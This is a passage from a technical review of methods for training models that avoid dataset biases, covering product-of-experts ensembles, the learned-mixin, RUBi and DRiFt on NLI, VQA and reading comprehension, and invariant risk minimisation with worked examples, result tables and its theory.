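Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues give the gradient, in which the update to log p_d(k | x) has weight 1 − p_a(k | x) when k is the correct label and −p_a(k | x) otherwise. If the biased classifier predicts the correct label with certainty, so does the combined prediction p_a, and the main model gets no gradient from the example. If the biased classifier gives every label equal probability, p_a equals p_d and the gradient is the same as in ordinary training.

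### The running example

In the 1,000 hypothetical sentence pairs, the bias-only model gives odds of 4 to 1 for contradiction when "not" is present and 4 to 1 against when it is absent. At the start of training, a main model that gives each label 50% leaves these odds unchanged. The table shows the resulting gradient on the correct label.

| Pairs | Number | Ordinary training | Product with the bias-only model |
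|---|---|---|---|
| "Not" present, contradiction | 400 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| "Not" present, other | 100 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| "Not" absent, contradiction | 100 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| "Not" absent, other | 400 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

In ordinary training, the pairs with "not" push towards contradiction with a total weight of 200 and away from it with a weight of 50, so the network quickly links the word to the label. With the product, both totals are 80, so they cancel out. The content cue still has an effect, because among the pairs where it points to contradiction, the contradictions contribute 300 × 0.2 + 75 × 0.8 = 120 and the other pairs contribute 25 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.2 = 40, a ratio of 3 to 1.

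After training, the main model gives the content cue its own odds of 3 to 1. When both cues point to contradiction, the combined odds are 12 to 1, which matches the 300 contradictions and 25 other pairs in that group. When "not" is present but the content points the other way, the combined odds of contradiction are 4 to 3, which matches the 100 contradictions and 75 other pairs. Used alone, the main model scores 75%, however "not" relates to the label in later data.

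In the example, the odds of contradiction are 16 times higher with "not" than without it. Real cues are weaker than this. Ravuru and Srivastava measured a ratio of 2.86 for "never" in MNLI.

The calculation also relies on the bias-only model's probabilities being accurate. *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) shows that, under this objective, the best main model's probabilities are proportional to p(y | x) divided by the bias-only model's probabilities, whether or not those are accurate. If the bias-only model gave odds of 9 to 1 for contradiction when it saw "not", instead of 4 to 1, the main model would learn odds of 4 to 9 and so treat the word as evidence against contradiction.

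When there are several known biases, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues multiply in a separate bias-only model for each one. The derivation requires the biases to be independent given the label. If two of these models both responded to "not", they would correct for it twice.

### Weighting examples instead

Clark and colleagues compared their ensembles with a simpler baseline that trains the main model alone on weighted examples. Each example's weight is one minus the probability that the bias-only model gives to the correct label. In the running example, the weight is 0.2 when "not" points to the correct label and 0.8 when it points to the wrong one, so the weighted data contain 80 contradictions and 80 other pairs with "not". With two balanced labels, this weighting corrects the bias as exactly as the product does.

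With three labels, the correction is no longer exact. Suppose a token appears with one label 80% of the time and with each of the other two 10% of the time. Examples with the first label get a weight of 0.2 and the others 0.9, so the first label still accounts for 47% of the weighted examples containing the token, compared with 33% if the token carried no information. Weighting each example by one over the bias-only probability would remove the association completely, but it can give rare examples very large weights. Xiong and colleagues show that such weighting has the same optimum as the product.

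Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' debiased focal loss raises the baseline's weight to a power, which they set to 2. For a weak bias and balanced labels, the power that removes the association is one less than the number of labels, so 2 suits three-way NLI. In the two-label example, a power of 2 would overcorrect, leaving "not" with 16 contradictions and 64 other pairs.

Some later work also uses the name "product of experts" for weighting schemes. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) divides each example's loss by a power of the bias-only model's confidence, meaning its highest probability for any label, right or wrong. In the running example this confidence is 0.8 for every pair, so all the weights would be equal and the method would correct nothing. On SNLI, the method reduced a small model's agreement with a hypothesis-only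 model from 49.9% to 45.0%, while accuracy fell from 89.3% to 89.1%. This is weak evidence of debiasing, because lower agreement does not mean the model is more accurate on data without the bias.

### Three synthetic biases and the learned-mixin

Clark and colleagues added artificial tokens to MNLI hypotheses to see when each method fails. They trained a recurrent network on the altered data and tested it with the tokens randomised. The bias-only model received only the first token as input.

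In the *Indicator* dataset, the first token matches the correct label 80% of the time. In *Excluder*, it matches the correct label only 3% of the time, so it mostly rules a label out. In *Dependent*, a second token at the end of the hypothesis indicates whether the first is reliable. In 80% of the examples, the end token is "0" and the first token is correct 90% of the time. In the rest, the end token is "1" and the first token is random.

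Weighting fails on Excluder because the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of about one half on nearly every example, so the weights are nearly equal. After weighting, the label named by the token is still correct only about 5.5% of the time, compared with 33% for an uninformative token.

The plain product fails on Dependent because the independence assumption does not hold. Over all the training pairs, the first token indicates the correct label about 79% of the time, so the bias-only model assigns that label a probability of 79% regardless of the end token. When the end token is "1", the correct probability is one third. A main model that saw only the two tokens would have to assign the label 6% to make the product one third. Clark and colleagues found this overcorrection in their trained model, which assigned the label 22.5% on average when the end token was "1". The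 same calculation gives 55% when the end token is "0", so the main model also retains some of the original bias.

They therefore let the main model decide how much to rely on the bias-only model for each input. In this version, the learned-mixin, the combined prediction is

softmax(log p(x) + t(x) · log b(x)),

where p(x) and b(x) are now the main and bias-only models' probabilities, and t(x) is a positive number computed from the main model's last hidden layer. Setting t(x) to 1 gives the plain product. On Dependent, t(x) fell to 0.00 when the end token was "1" and averaged 1.91 otherwise. In the cases where the product had overcorrected, the main model now gave the named label 34.5% on average, close to the correct third.

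The extra freedom also lets the main model learn the bias itself and set t(x) to zero everywhere, which turns the method back into ordinary training. To prevent this, Clark and colleagues added a penalty on the entropy of softmax(t(x) · log b(x)), the bias-only model's scaled contribution. This entropy is highest when t(x) is zero, because the contribution is then uniform.

The table gives accuracy with randomised tokens, followed by accuracy on data with the same bias as in training. The last row is for a model trained on randomised tokens.

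| Method | Indicator | Excluder | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.4%, 86.5% | 68.1%, 83.6% | 63.2%, 87.9% |
| Reweighting | 75.4%, 82.7% | 70.4%, 83.3% | 69.8%, 85.5% |
| Bias product | 76.3%, 81.3% | 77.3%, 80.4% | 71.9%, 85.0% |
| Learned-mixin | 76.3%, 81.4% | 77.8%, 78.9% | 75.8%, 77.7% |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | 76.8%, 77.7% | 77.9%, 78.6% | 75.8%, 76.7% |
| Trained without the bias | 78.9% | 78.9% | 78.9% |

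With the learned-mixin, the main model scores within about three points of a model trained without the bias. The penalty was unnecessary here because t(x) did not collapse to zero.

However, the penalty keeps falling as t(x) grows. In the running example, the entropy of the bias-only contribution is 1 bit when t(x) is 0, 0.72 bits when it is 1 and 0.32 bits when it is 2. Raising t(x) to 2 turns odds of 4 to 1 into 16 to 1, so the main model has to give "not" odds of 1 to 4 to keep the combined prediction right. A strong penalty can therefore reverse a bias instead of removing it. Xiong and colleagues also note that the learned-mixin, unlike the product, is not guaranteed to recover the intended predictor.

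### RUBi

*RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019) introduced a related method for visual question answering. During training, a branch that receives only the question produces a mask, with a number between 0 and 1 for each possible answer, which multiplies the main model's scores. The branch is discarded after training.

In the paper's illustration, the question is what colour a banana is, and most bananas in the training data are yellow. The mask is 0.8 for "yellow" and lower for the other colours. When the picture shows a yellow banana, the mask raises the predicted probability of the right answer from 0.8 to 0.94, so the loss falls from 0.22 to 0.06 and the example contributes little to training. When the banana is green, the mask lowers the predicted probability of the right answer, and the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.20.

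The mask multiplies scores instead of probabilities, so the derivation of the product does not apply. A mask near zero lowers a positive score but raises a negative one, so its effect depends on how the main model scales its outputs. The branch trains jointly with the main model and has its own loss for predicting the answer from the question. UpDn scored 44.2% on VQA-CP with this loss, 39.5% without it, and 39.7% with ordinary training. The paper's own architecture dropped by only one point without the loss.

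RUBi also raised SAN's accuracy from 25.0% to 37.6%, and that of the paper's own architecture from 38.5% to 47.1%, averaged over five runs. Sampling the training data so that answers were equally common within each question type raised that architecture's accuracy only to 42.1%. On the standard split, RUBi reduced the architecture's accuracy from 63.1% to 61.2%.

### VQA-CP

Clark and colleagues paired the same UpDn model with a bias-only model whose only input was the question type. Ordinary training scored 39.2% on VQA-CP. Reweighting scored 40.1% and the plain product 39.9%, both below the adversarial result of Ramakrishnan and colleagues. The learned-mixin scored 48.7%, and 52.1% with the entropy penalty.

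The difference between the product and the learned-mixin suggests that question type reliably predicts the answer to some questions and is useless for others. In training, the answer to questions starting "Is this a" was usually "no". The learned-mixin set t(x) to 4.65 for "Is this a black bear?" but to 0.00 for "Is this a photo or painting?", which cannot be answered with "no". Across the test data, t(x) had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the bias-only model's expected accuracy.

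Clark and colleagues did not report how much this reduced performance on the standard split. *Counterfactual VQA* (Niu, Tang and colleagues, 2020) gives those figures for UpDn, along with VQA-CP results by answer type.

| Method | VQA-CP, yes/no | VQA-CP, number | VQA-CP, other | Standard split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 42.3% | 11.9% | 46.1% | 63.5% |
| RUBi | 67.1% | 17.5% | 39.6% | Not given |
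| Learned-mixin | 72.8% | 14.6% | 45.6% | 63.3% |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | 72.6% | 31.1% | 47.0% | 56.4% |

Almost all of the learned-mixin's gain came from yes/no questions, and accuracy on the standard split fell by only 0.2 points. Adding the penalty doubled accuracy on number questions but lowered accuracy on the standard split by seven points, with yes/no accuracy there falling from 81.2% to 65.1%. Niu and colleagues conclude that the penalty overcorrects, and the earlier arithmetic suggests why. VQA-CP would hardly reveal the problem, because the usual training answers are mostly wrong in its test set and a model that is biased against them gains accuracy. Clark and colleagues also chose the penalty's strength using the test data, and the best values ranged from 0.005 on two of the synthetic datasets to 2.0 on reading comprehension.

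### HANS

HANS tests whether NLI models rely on word overlap. For this test, Clark and colleagues used a linear classifier with five features as the bias-only model. Two features recorded whether the hypothesis was a subsequence of the premise and whether all its words appeared in the premise, and the other three measured how much the two overlapped. The table gives the results for BERT trained on MNLI, averaged over eight runs, and also splits the HANS results by correct answer.

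| Method | HANS | Entailment pairs | Non-entailment pairs | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.4% | 98.4% | 26.4% | 84.2% |
| Reweighting | 69.2% | 77.8% | 60.6% | 83.5% |
| Bias product | 67.9% | 64.7% | 71.2% | 83.0% |
| Learned-mixin | 64.0% | 98.1% | 29.9% | 84.3% |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | 66.2% | 96.1% | 36.2% | 84.0% |

Simple reweighting did best overall, although the theory behind it is weaker. Part of the improvement came from answering "non-entailment" more often. With the product, accuracy rose by 45 points on non-entailment pairs and fell by 34 on entailment pairs. On the pairs that test plain word overlap, the fall outweighed the rise, so the product lowered accuracy from 72.7% to 67.5%, while reweighting left it unchanged. Both methods improved accuracy on pairs in which the hypothesis is an unbroken run of the premise's words or a grammatical unit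 within it. The product raised accuracy by 12 points on the first kind and 9 on the second, so the main model had become better at telling entailment from non-entailment.

The recurrent network gained less. Its HANS score rose from 50.6% to 53.7% with the product, while its MNLI score fell from 78.7% to 76.6%.

He and colleagues tested the same BERT model on HANS. The table shows their F1 scores for the non-entailment label in each of the three groups of pairs, followed by accuracy on MNLI.

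| Training | Word overlap | Unbroken run | Grammatical unit | MNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.8 | 0.4 | 11.9 | 84.5% |
| DRiFt, hypothesis-only | 79.8 | 23.7 | 40.8 | 84.3% |
| DRiFt, bag of words | 75.2 | 29.5 | 40.3 | 82.1% |
| DRiFt, handcrafted features | 70.9 | 41.2 | 61.0 | 81.7% |

F1 for the entailment label also rose in all three groups with every bias-only model, unlike in Clark and colleagues' results. The handcrafted features did best in two of the groups. This fits the theory, since they capture word overlap directly and a classifier using them correctly labelled no non-entailment pairs in HANS. But the hypothesis-only model did best in the word-overlap group, even though it can't measure overlap without the premise.

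Variation between training runs may explain some of this. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MNLI 100 times. Accuracy on MNLI ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%, but accuracy on the HANS pairs that swap subject and object ranged from 0% to 66.2%. The ordinary BERT models in the two ensemble studies also differed widely. He and colleagues' F1 of 7.8 means that their model recognised about 4% of the non-entailment pairs in the word-overlap group, while Clark and colleagues' model recognised 49%. Clark and colleagues noticed the high variance and suspected that the ensembles made it worse.

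### What the main model loses

He and colleagues also tested a cruder method, which deletes every training example that the bias-only model gets right. Like deleting the contradictions that contain "not", this can leave a cue negatively correlated with its usual label. On MNLI, deletion based on the handcrafted features cut BERT's accuracy from 84.5% to 51.7%, and on HANS BERT predicted "non-entailment" almost every time.

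DRiFt avoids the worst of this because it keeps every example, but it still loses accuracy when the bias-only model is too accurate. The bag-of-words classifier scored 81.2% on SNLI, far more than superficial cues alone should allow, so it must capture part of the real task. With that classifier as the bias-only model, BERT fell from 90.8% to 84.7%. A much simpler network, which compares words without regard to their order, fell from 85.3% to 62.6% because the bias-only model had already captured most of what the network could learn. With the hypothesis-only model, BERT lost only 1.0 point and the simpler network 1.4.

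A controlled experiment separates these effects. He et al. added a label name to the start of each SNLI hypothesis. In the training set, the name was correct for a fixed share of examples, called the cheating rate, and random for the rest. In the test set, it was always random. They used the hypothesis-only model as the bias-only model, a choice a designer might make after suspecting a problem with the hypotheses but not knowing what it is.

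At a cheating rate of 90%, ordinary training lost about 20% of its accuracy, while DRiFt lost at most about 5%. At low cheating rates, DRiFt scored below ordinary training because the hypothesis-only model also learned useful information, which the main model then failed to learn fully. A bias-only model that saw only the added name would avoid this problem. It would predict the cheating examples with certainty, so they would contribute no gradient, and the main model would train as usual on the rest. He et al. simulated this case by deleting the cheating examples, and the resulting model beat ordinary training at every cheating rate. Its accuracy still fell at high cheating rates, but only because few examples remained.

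At a rate of 100%, the bias-only model is always certain and right, so the gradient is zero everywhere and the main model learns nothing. No ensemble can help in that case, and the designer needs different data. Clark and colleagues describe a milder form of this problem, in which their ensembles effectively shrink the training set because the main model has little to learn from examples that the bias-only model already solves. They would prefer a method that made the main model solve those examples another way, but thought this would require controlling how it solves each one.

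He and colleagues also used stress tests that add irrelevant phrases such as "false is not true" to the sentences. With the added negation, ordinary BERT's F1 on entailment was 2.4. DRiFt raised it to 17.9 with the bag-of-words model, but only to 4.3 with the handcrafted features, which include "not". The handcrafted classifier scored 37.5 on its own, so the phrases evidently disrupted BERT through something other than the bias this classifier had learned.

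### Fact-checking and the hard SNLI pairs

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also tested their methods on FEVER, where a model decides whether evidence from Wikipedia supports a claim. A model can often predict the label from the claim alone, so they tested BERT on a balanced set in which every claim appears with each label. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 66.3% with the product and to 64.0% with debiased focal loss. RUBi, adapted to text, reached only 57.6%. The order was reversed on VQA-CP, where RUBi improved UpDn by 4.5 points and the plain product improved it by less than one. On ordinary FEVER data, accuracy rose from 86.0% to 86.5% with the product but fell by three points with debiased focal loss.

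On the hard SNLI pairs, Belinkov and colleagues' adversarial training had lowered the accuracy of the InferSent network. With the same network, the product of experts raised accuracy by 4.8 points and scored 7.4 points above the adversarial version. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues say the adversary failed because it removed information that the task needs. The product does not require the encoder to remove information, so the model can still use the word "not" when the task needs it. BERT gained less, 1.6 points from the product and 2.5 from debiased focal loss.

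### Reading comprehension

Clark and colleagues also applied their ensembles to SQuAD, where a model finds the answer to a question in a passage. Models tend to pick a sentence that shares many words with the question. Adversarial SQuAD targets this tendency by adding a distractor sentence that resembles the question but does not answer it. The bias-only model scored each sentence by its word overlap with the question, giving rare words more weight. A filtered version ignored pronouns and numbers, because the distractors never repeat the question's pronouns or numbers. The table gives F1 on the main adversarial set, then on ordinary SQuAD.

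| Method | Filtered bias-only model | Unfiltered bias-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 42.5, 80.6 | 42.5, 80.6 |
| Reweighting | 41.6, 80.6 | 42.7, 80.5 |
| Bias product | 47.2, 78.6 | 44.4, 78.2 |
| Learned-mixin | 42.3, 80.4 | 42.0, 80.5 |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | 51.8, 75.9 | 48.3, 74.1 |

The learned-mixin had no effect here without the penalty, because t(x) fell to an average of 0.13 with the filtered model. The penalty raised that average to 5.16 and improved the adversarial score by nine points over ordinary training, but it lowered the ordinary SQuAD score by almost five points. The filtered model helped more partly because Clark and colleagues designed it around the way the distractors were written. A designer who knew only that models rely too much on shared words would have built the unfiltered model.

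They built a further test, TriviaQA-CP, by removing all questions about places from the training data and testing on those questions, and made a second version with questions about people. The bias-only model used automatic labels for the names of people, places and organisations in the passage. On places, the product raised the share of exactly correct answers from 41.2% to 44.4%, and accuracy on ordinary questions from 59.3% to 60.0%. The learned-mixin with the penalty reached 47.8% on places but lost 1.5 points on ordinary questions. On people, the product gained less than one point. Clark and colleagues suggest that the main model had trouble telling people from organisations and other groups, and so had never learned a strong bias against naming a person.

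## Invariant risk minimisation, 2016 to 2019

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) requires only environments in which the bias differs in strength, without labels for the bias or a model of it. It grew out of a statistical method for finding causes.

### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from the principle that the relation between a variable Y and all of its direct causes stays the same unless something acts on Y itself. If something changes only the other variables, that relation holds, but the relation between Y and its effects can change.

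Their method, which reached a journal in 2016, assumes that some set S of the input variables satisfies

Y = μ + γ · X_S + ε

in every environment, with the same coefficients γ and with noise ε that is independent of X_S and has the same distribution everywhere. To find this set, they regress Y on every possible subset of the variables and test whether the coefficients and the leftover errors match across environments. They then keep only the variables that appear in every subset that passes.

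If each test wrongly rejects a truly invariant subset at most 5% of the time, then with at least 95% probability every variable the method keeps belongs to the true set S. This is because S passes its test at least 95% of the time, and whenever it passes, no variable outside S can appear in every passing subset.

The guarantee covers only false discoveries, and the method may find no causes at all. With a single environment it should always find none, because the empty subset then satisfies the condition. In linear models with Gaussian noise, the method can identify all the direct causes if, for example, each variable other than Y is disturbed on its own in some environment. The user does not need to know which variables were disturbed in which environments.

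Peters and colleagues allow a designer to create environments by splitting a dataset on a variable that Y does not influence, such as one that precedes Y in time, but not on Y or its effects. In the running example, the presence of "not" is an effect of Y, and splitting the 1,000 pairs on it would make the content cue look unreliable. Of the pairs whose content points to contradiction, 92% would be contradictions in one part and 43% in the other.

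In the doctoral thesis *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, Arjovsky (2019) names three drawbacks of searching over subsets of variables. The number of subsets doubles with each added variable, so 20 variables give about a million. If the data depart even slightly from the assumptions, the tests can reject the true causes along with everything else. The search also makes little sense for images, because a cow can appear anywhere in a photograph and no fixed subset of pixels has a stable relation to the label.

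### The invariant predictor and the IRM problem

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, therefore learn a representation instead of selecting variables. Let Φ be a function that maps an input to a representation, w a classifier that takes this representation as input, and R^e the average loss in environment e. Φ gives an invariant predictor if a single w is optimal in every environment, meaning that no other classifier on the same representation has a lower R^e for any e.

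A representation that discards everything also meets this definition whenever the labels are equally common in every environment, so IRM looks for the invariant predictor with the lowest training loss:

minimise over Φ and w: Σ_e R^e(w∘Φ)

subject to: w minimises R^e(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every training environment e.

The problem has two levels, because checking the constraint for any candidate Φ means solving another minimisation problem in each environment.

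Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, restates the constraint in terms of probability. With cross-entropy loss and no restriction on the classifier, it is equivalent to

Y ⊥ E | Φ(X),

where E is the environment. Once the representation is known, the environment gives no further information about the label.

### A regression with one cause and one effect

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with three variables. X₁ is a cause of Y and X₂ is an effect of it:

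X₁ ← Gaussian(0, σ²)
Y ← X₁ + Gaussian(0, σ²)
X₂ ← Y + Gaussian(0, 1)

The two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. The table gives the least-squares coefficients for predicting Y in each.

| Inputs used | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Only the regression on the cause, X₁, keeps the same coefficient across environments, but it is far less accurate in training. Its mean squared errors are 10 and 20, compared with 0.91 and 0.95 for the regression on both variables. Ordinary training on the pooled data gives X₁ a weight of 0.06 and X₂ a weight of 0.94. If a later environment fixed X₂ at a million regardless of Y, this predictor would be wrong by more than 900,000.

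Two alternatives also fail here. Minimising the loss in the worst training environment amounts to reweighting the environments, which keeps the weight on X₂ between 0.909 and 0.952. Invariant causal prediction rejects X₁ because the errors from regressing Y on X₁ have a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. IRM accepts X₁ because the best prediction of Y from X₁ is the same in both.

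### From the IRM problem to IRMv1

To make the problem trainable by gradient descent, Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the constraint with a penalty that measures how far w is from optimal in each environment. The obvious choice is the squared distance between w and that environment's best classifier, but this would push gradient descent away from the solution. Suppose the representation keeps X₁ and multiplies X₂ by a small number c. The best classifier undoes the scaling with a weight proportional to 1/c, so the penalty grows without limit as c approaches zero, then drops to zero at the solution, c = 0.

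For a linear classifier with squared error, "Invariant Risk Minimization" instead used the squared gradient of the loss with respect to w. This is zero exactly when w is optimal, and it changes smoothly with c.

A loophole remains, because dividing the representation by a large number and multiplying w by the same number shrinks the gradient towards zero without changing any prediction. "Invariant Risk Minimization" closes it by fixing w in advance, which loses no generality in principle because Φ can absorb any rescaling.

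The fixed classifier can even be a single number. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a linear predictor v can be split into a representation and a classifier that is optimal in every environment if and only if

v · ∇R^e(v) = 0 for every e.

The left side is the rate at which the loss changes when every output of the predictor is multiplied by w, measured at w = 1. The practical method, IRMv1, extends this to other losses and to neural networks:

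minimise over Φ: Σ_e [ R^e(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w R^e(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1.0.

Φ is now the whole predictor, and w is a fixed dummy classifier used only to check whether scaling the outputs up or down would help in some environment. When λ is zero, IRMv1 is ordinary training.

In the three-variable example, the condition on the gradient is enough to find the cause. For a predictor aX₁ + bX₂, it works out as

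σ² [(a + b)(1 − a − b) + b(1 − b)] = b².

One value of σ² allows infinitely many solutions, but with two values both sides of the equation must be zero, so b = 0 and a is either 0 or 1. The predictor with a = 0 always outputs zero and has a high loss, which leaves a = 1, the regression on the cause.

Neural networks are a more complicated case. The penalty makes the problem non-convex even for linear predictors, so the result can depend on where training starts. The dummy classifier also checks only one way of improving a predictor. Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether predictors that are not invariant could have both a low loss and a low penalty, and later work found some that do.

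Squaring a gradient estimated from a small batch gives too large a value on average, because sampling noise adds to the result. IRMv1 avoids this by multiplying the gradients from two separate batches of the same environment.

In their first experiment, Arjovsky and colleagues enlarged X₁ and X₂ to ten dimensions each and tried eight variants, some with hidden common causes and some with the inputs scrambled together. IRMv1, trained on three environments, estimated the weights more accurately than ordinary training in every variant, usually by orders of magnitude. Invariant causal prediction rejected most of the true causes.

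### The running example in two environments

The two batches of the running example can serve as environments, and half the examples in each are contradictions. The "not" cue agrees with the label 90% of the time in the first batch and 70% in the second, while the content cue agrees with the label 75% of the time in both.

The exact IRM problem is small enough to solve by hand. The two cues have four combinations, and a representation can keep these apart or merge some of them, which gives 15 possibilities. Any combination left on its own has a different share of contradictions in each environment. When "not" is present and the content points the other way, for example, the share is 75% in the first environment and 44% in the second. Only three representations pass:

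- one that merges everything
- one that records only whether the cues agree with each other
- one that records only the content cue

The first two leave the label at 50%, so the lowest loss belongs to the content cue.

For IRMv1, take a predictor that uses only "not" and gives it the pooled odds of 4 to 1. Its output is plus or minus ln 4, or 1.386. In an environment where "not" agrees with the label in a share s of the pairs, the gradient for the dummy classifier is

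1.386 × (0.8 − s).

The gradient is −0.139 in the first environment, where the predictor is not confident enough, and +0.139 in the second, where it is too confident. The best multipliers would be 1.58 and 0.61, respectively. On the pooled data the two gradients cancel, so ordinary training does not detect the disagreement. IRMv1 squares the gradients before adding them, which gives a penalty of about 0.019 in each environment.

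| Predictor | Gradients | Penalty in each environment | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not" only | −0.139, +0.139 | 0.019 | 0.500 |
| Both cues | −0.087, +0.087 | 0.008 | 0.415 |
| Content only | 0, 0 | 0 | 0.562 |

The penalties are small compared with the differences in loss, so content alone has the lowest total of the three only if λ is above about 19. The penalty grows with the square of the gap between the environments. If "not" agreed with the label 85% and 75% of the time, the penalty on the first predictor would fall to a quarter, and λ would have to be correspondingly larger.

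### Coloured MNIST

The best-known test of IRM is Coloured MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues made from a standard set of handwritten digits. The label is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, but they flipped it at random in 25% of the images. A predictor that uses only the digit's shape therefore has an expected accuracy of at most 75%. They then gave each label a colour, red or green, and coloured the images so that colour matches the final label in 80% of the images in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment.

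The table gives average accuracies over ten runs, with standard deviations. The greyscale model used ordinary training on images without colour.

| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% ± 0.2 | 17.1% ± 0.6 |
| IRM | 70.8% ± 0.9 | 66.9% ± 2.5 |
| Greyscale model | 73.5% ± 0.2 | 73.0% ± 0.4 |
| Best possible invariant predictor | 75% | 75% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

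The ordinary network relied mostly on colour. A rule using only colour would score 85% in training and 10% on the test. No rule based on colour and shape has an expected training accuracy above 85%, so the network probably also memorised some of the flipped labels.

IRM removed most, but not all, of the network's reliance on colour without anyone specifying colour as the bias. Its test accuracy was six points below the greyscale model's and varied more between runs. Arjovsky and colleagues also plotted how often the label was 1 at each level of the network's output, and found that the environments still differed at extreme outputs. They suspect that too few images fell there to estimate the difference.

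The test suits the method well because the core feature is equally reliable in every environment, while the spurious one, colour, varies in strength between the two training environments, and label noise makes it the better predictor in both. Lopez-Paz, a co-author of the IRM paper, wrote in 2026 that there had been limited evidence that IRM was better than ordinary training.

### When invariance in training carries over

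IRM can enforce invariance only across the training environments, while the designer needs it in new ones. If it does hold everywhere, the benefit is easy to state. Arjovsky proves that when the label's probabilities given the representation differ by at most δ between any two environments, and the loss never exceeds C, the loss in a new environment is at most Cδ above the training loss. (The training loss here is the worst average at any value of the representation.)

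The main theorem of the IRM paper gives conditions under which invariance carries over in the linear case. It assumes that

Y = γ · Z₁ + ε and X = S(Z₁, Z₂),

where Z₁ is the core part, ε is noise with mean zero that is independent of Z₁, and S is a linear map that scrambles Z₁ together with a spurious part Z₂. Z₂ can be correlated with Z₁ and with the noise in any way, and differently in each environment. Some linear map must be able to recover Z₁ from X.

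Let d be the number of input dimensions and r the rank of the representation, meaning the number of independent directions that it keeps. The theorem requires more than d − r + d/r training environments, and they must be in "linear general position". This means that for every non-zero vector x, the vectors

E^e[XXᵀ] x − E^e[Xε],

one per environment, together span more than d − r dimensions. If so, a linear predictor that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments that fit the model.

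The proof assumes, for contradiction, that the predictor differs from the true one by x. Optimality in each environment would then force all of these vectors into the space that the representation discards, which has only d − r dimensions, too few to contain them.

General position is a mild condition in one sense, since almost every choice of covariance matrices for the inputs satisfies it. But two random halves of one dataset don't satisfy it, because they have the same distribution. The required number of environments is harder to meet. With ten input dimensions, a representation of rank 5 requires eight environments and one of rank 1 requires 20. This requirement is also stricter than necessary, since two environments were enough in the three-variable example, where the condition requires four.

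The thesis has a similar theorem for nonlinear predictors, in which the number of environments required grows with the number of parameters, but Arjovsky could not show that its version of general position usually holds. A more encouraging result covers a binary label with a hidden cause and a binary effect, which is a copy of the label flipped at a different rate in each environment. Two environments are enough for almost any two flip rates, and the invariant representation with the lowest error recovers exactly the cause. Coloured MNIST and the running example both have this structure. However, the result applies to exact invariance, not to the weaker condition that IRMv1 checks.

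### Why matching feature distributions is different

Like IRM, domain-adversarial training uses several environments, but it trains the representation to have the same distribution in all of them. It aims for Φ(X) ⊥ E, while IRM aims for Y ⊥ E | Φ(X), and the two conditions can favour different features.

In the running example, "not" appears in half of the pairs in both environments, so an adversary given only "not" cannot distinguish the environments. The same is true of the content cue. An adversary given both cues can distinguish them, because the cues agree in 70% of the pairs in the first environment and 60% in the second. Of the two single-cue representations, the one using "not" has the lower training loss, so matching distributions selects the spurious feature.

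Requiring the representation to have the same distribution in every environment can also rule out a good predictor. Arjovsky and colleagues consider two environments that differ only in how common the labels are, with label 1 making up 50% of the first and 90% of the second. If the representation has the same distribution in both, the predictions do too. A classifier that makes no errors in the first environment predicts label 1 half the time, so it must also predict label 1 half the time in the second, where its accuracy can be at most 60%. (The paper gives 20%, but the correct result from its own figures is 60%.) Ordinary training on the first environment could have produced a classifier that works in both.

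*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves a general lower bound of this kind on the combined error in the two environments. As *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) states it, if the features match perfectly and there is no error in the first environment, the error in the second must exceed half the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the label distributions, a measure of how much they differ. The bound is loose, since in the example it is less than 8% while the true minimum error is 40%.

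A third option is to match the distributions separately for each label, so that Φ(X) ⊥ E | Y. This works in the running example because, within each label, the content cue is equally common in every environment, while the frequency of "not" varies. Arjovsky and colleagues accept that it could also solve Coloured MNIST, but object that it fails when the mix of inputs changes. Suppose that, in every environment, 75% of the pairs whose content points to contradiction are contradictions, as are 25% of the other pairs. If the content points to contradiction in 50% of the pairs in one environment and 80% in another, it does so for 75% of the contradictions in the first and 92% in the second. Matching within labels would therefore reject a cue that IRM would keep.

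The objection also works in reverse. The content cue could be right for 75% of the pairs with each label in every environment, while contradictions make up half of one environment and 80% of another. A pair whose content points to contradiction would then be a contradiction 75% of the time in the first environment and 92% in the second, so IRM would reject the cue, whereas matching within labels would keep it. The choice between the two methods depends on whether the environments differ in their inputs or in their labels. Arjovsky and colleagues mostly have differing inputs in mind, since people usually label photographs that already exist. SNLI and MNLI, where the label came before the hypothesis, are closer to the case of differing labels.

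## Proofs of when invariant risk minimisation succeeds and fails, 2020 to 2026

The original paper on invariant risk minimisation (IRM) did not show what happens with fewer environments than its linear theorem requires, or whether a predictor that relies on a spurious feature can have both a low loss and a low IRMv1 penalty. Later proofs answered both questions, and the results were mostly unfavourable to IRM.

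### How many environments a linear predictor needs

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed a model in which the label y is +1 or −1 and the features are Gaussian around means that depend on it:

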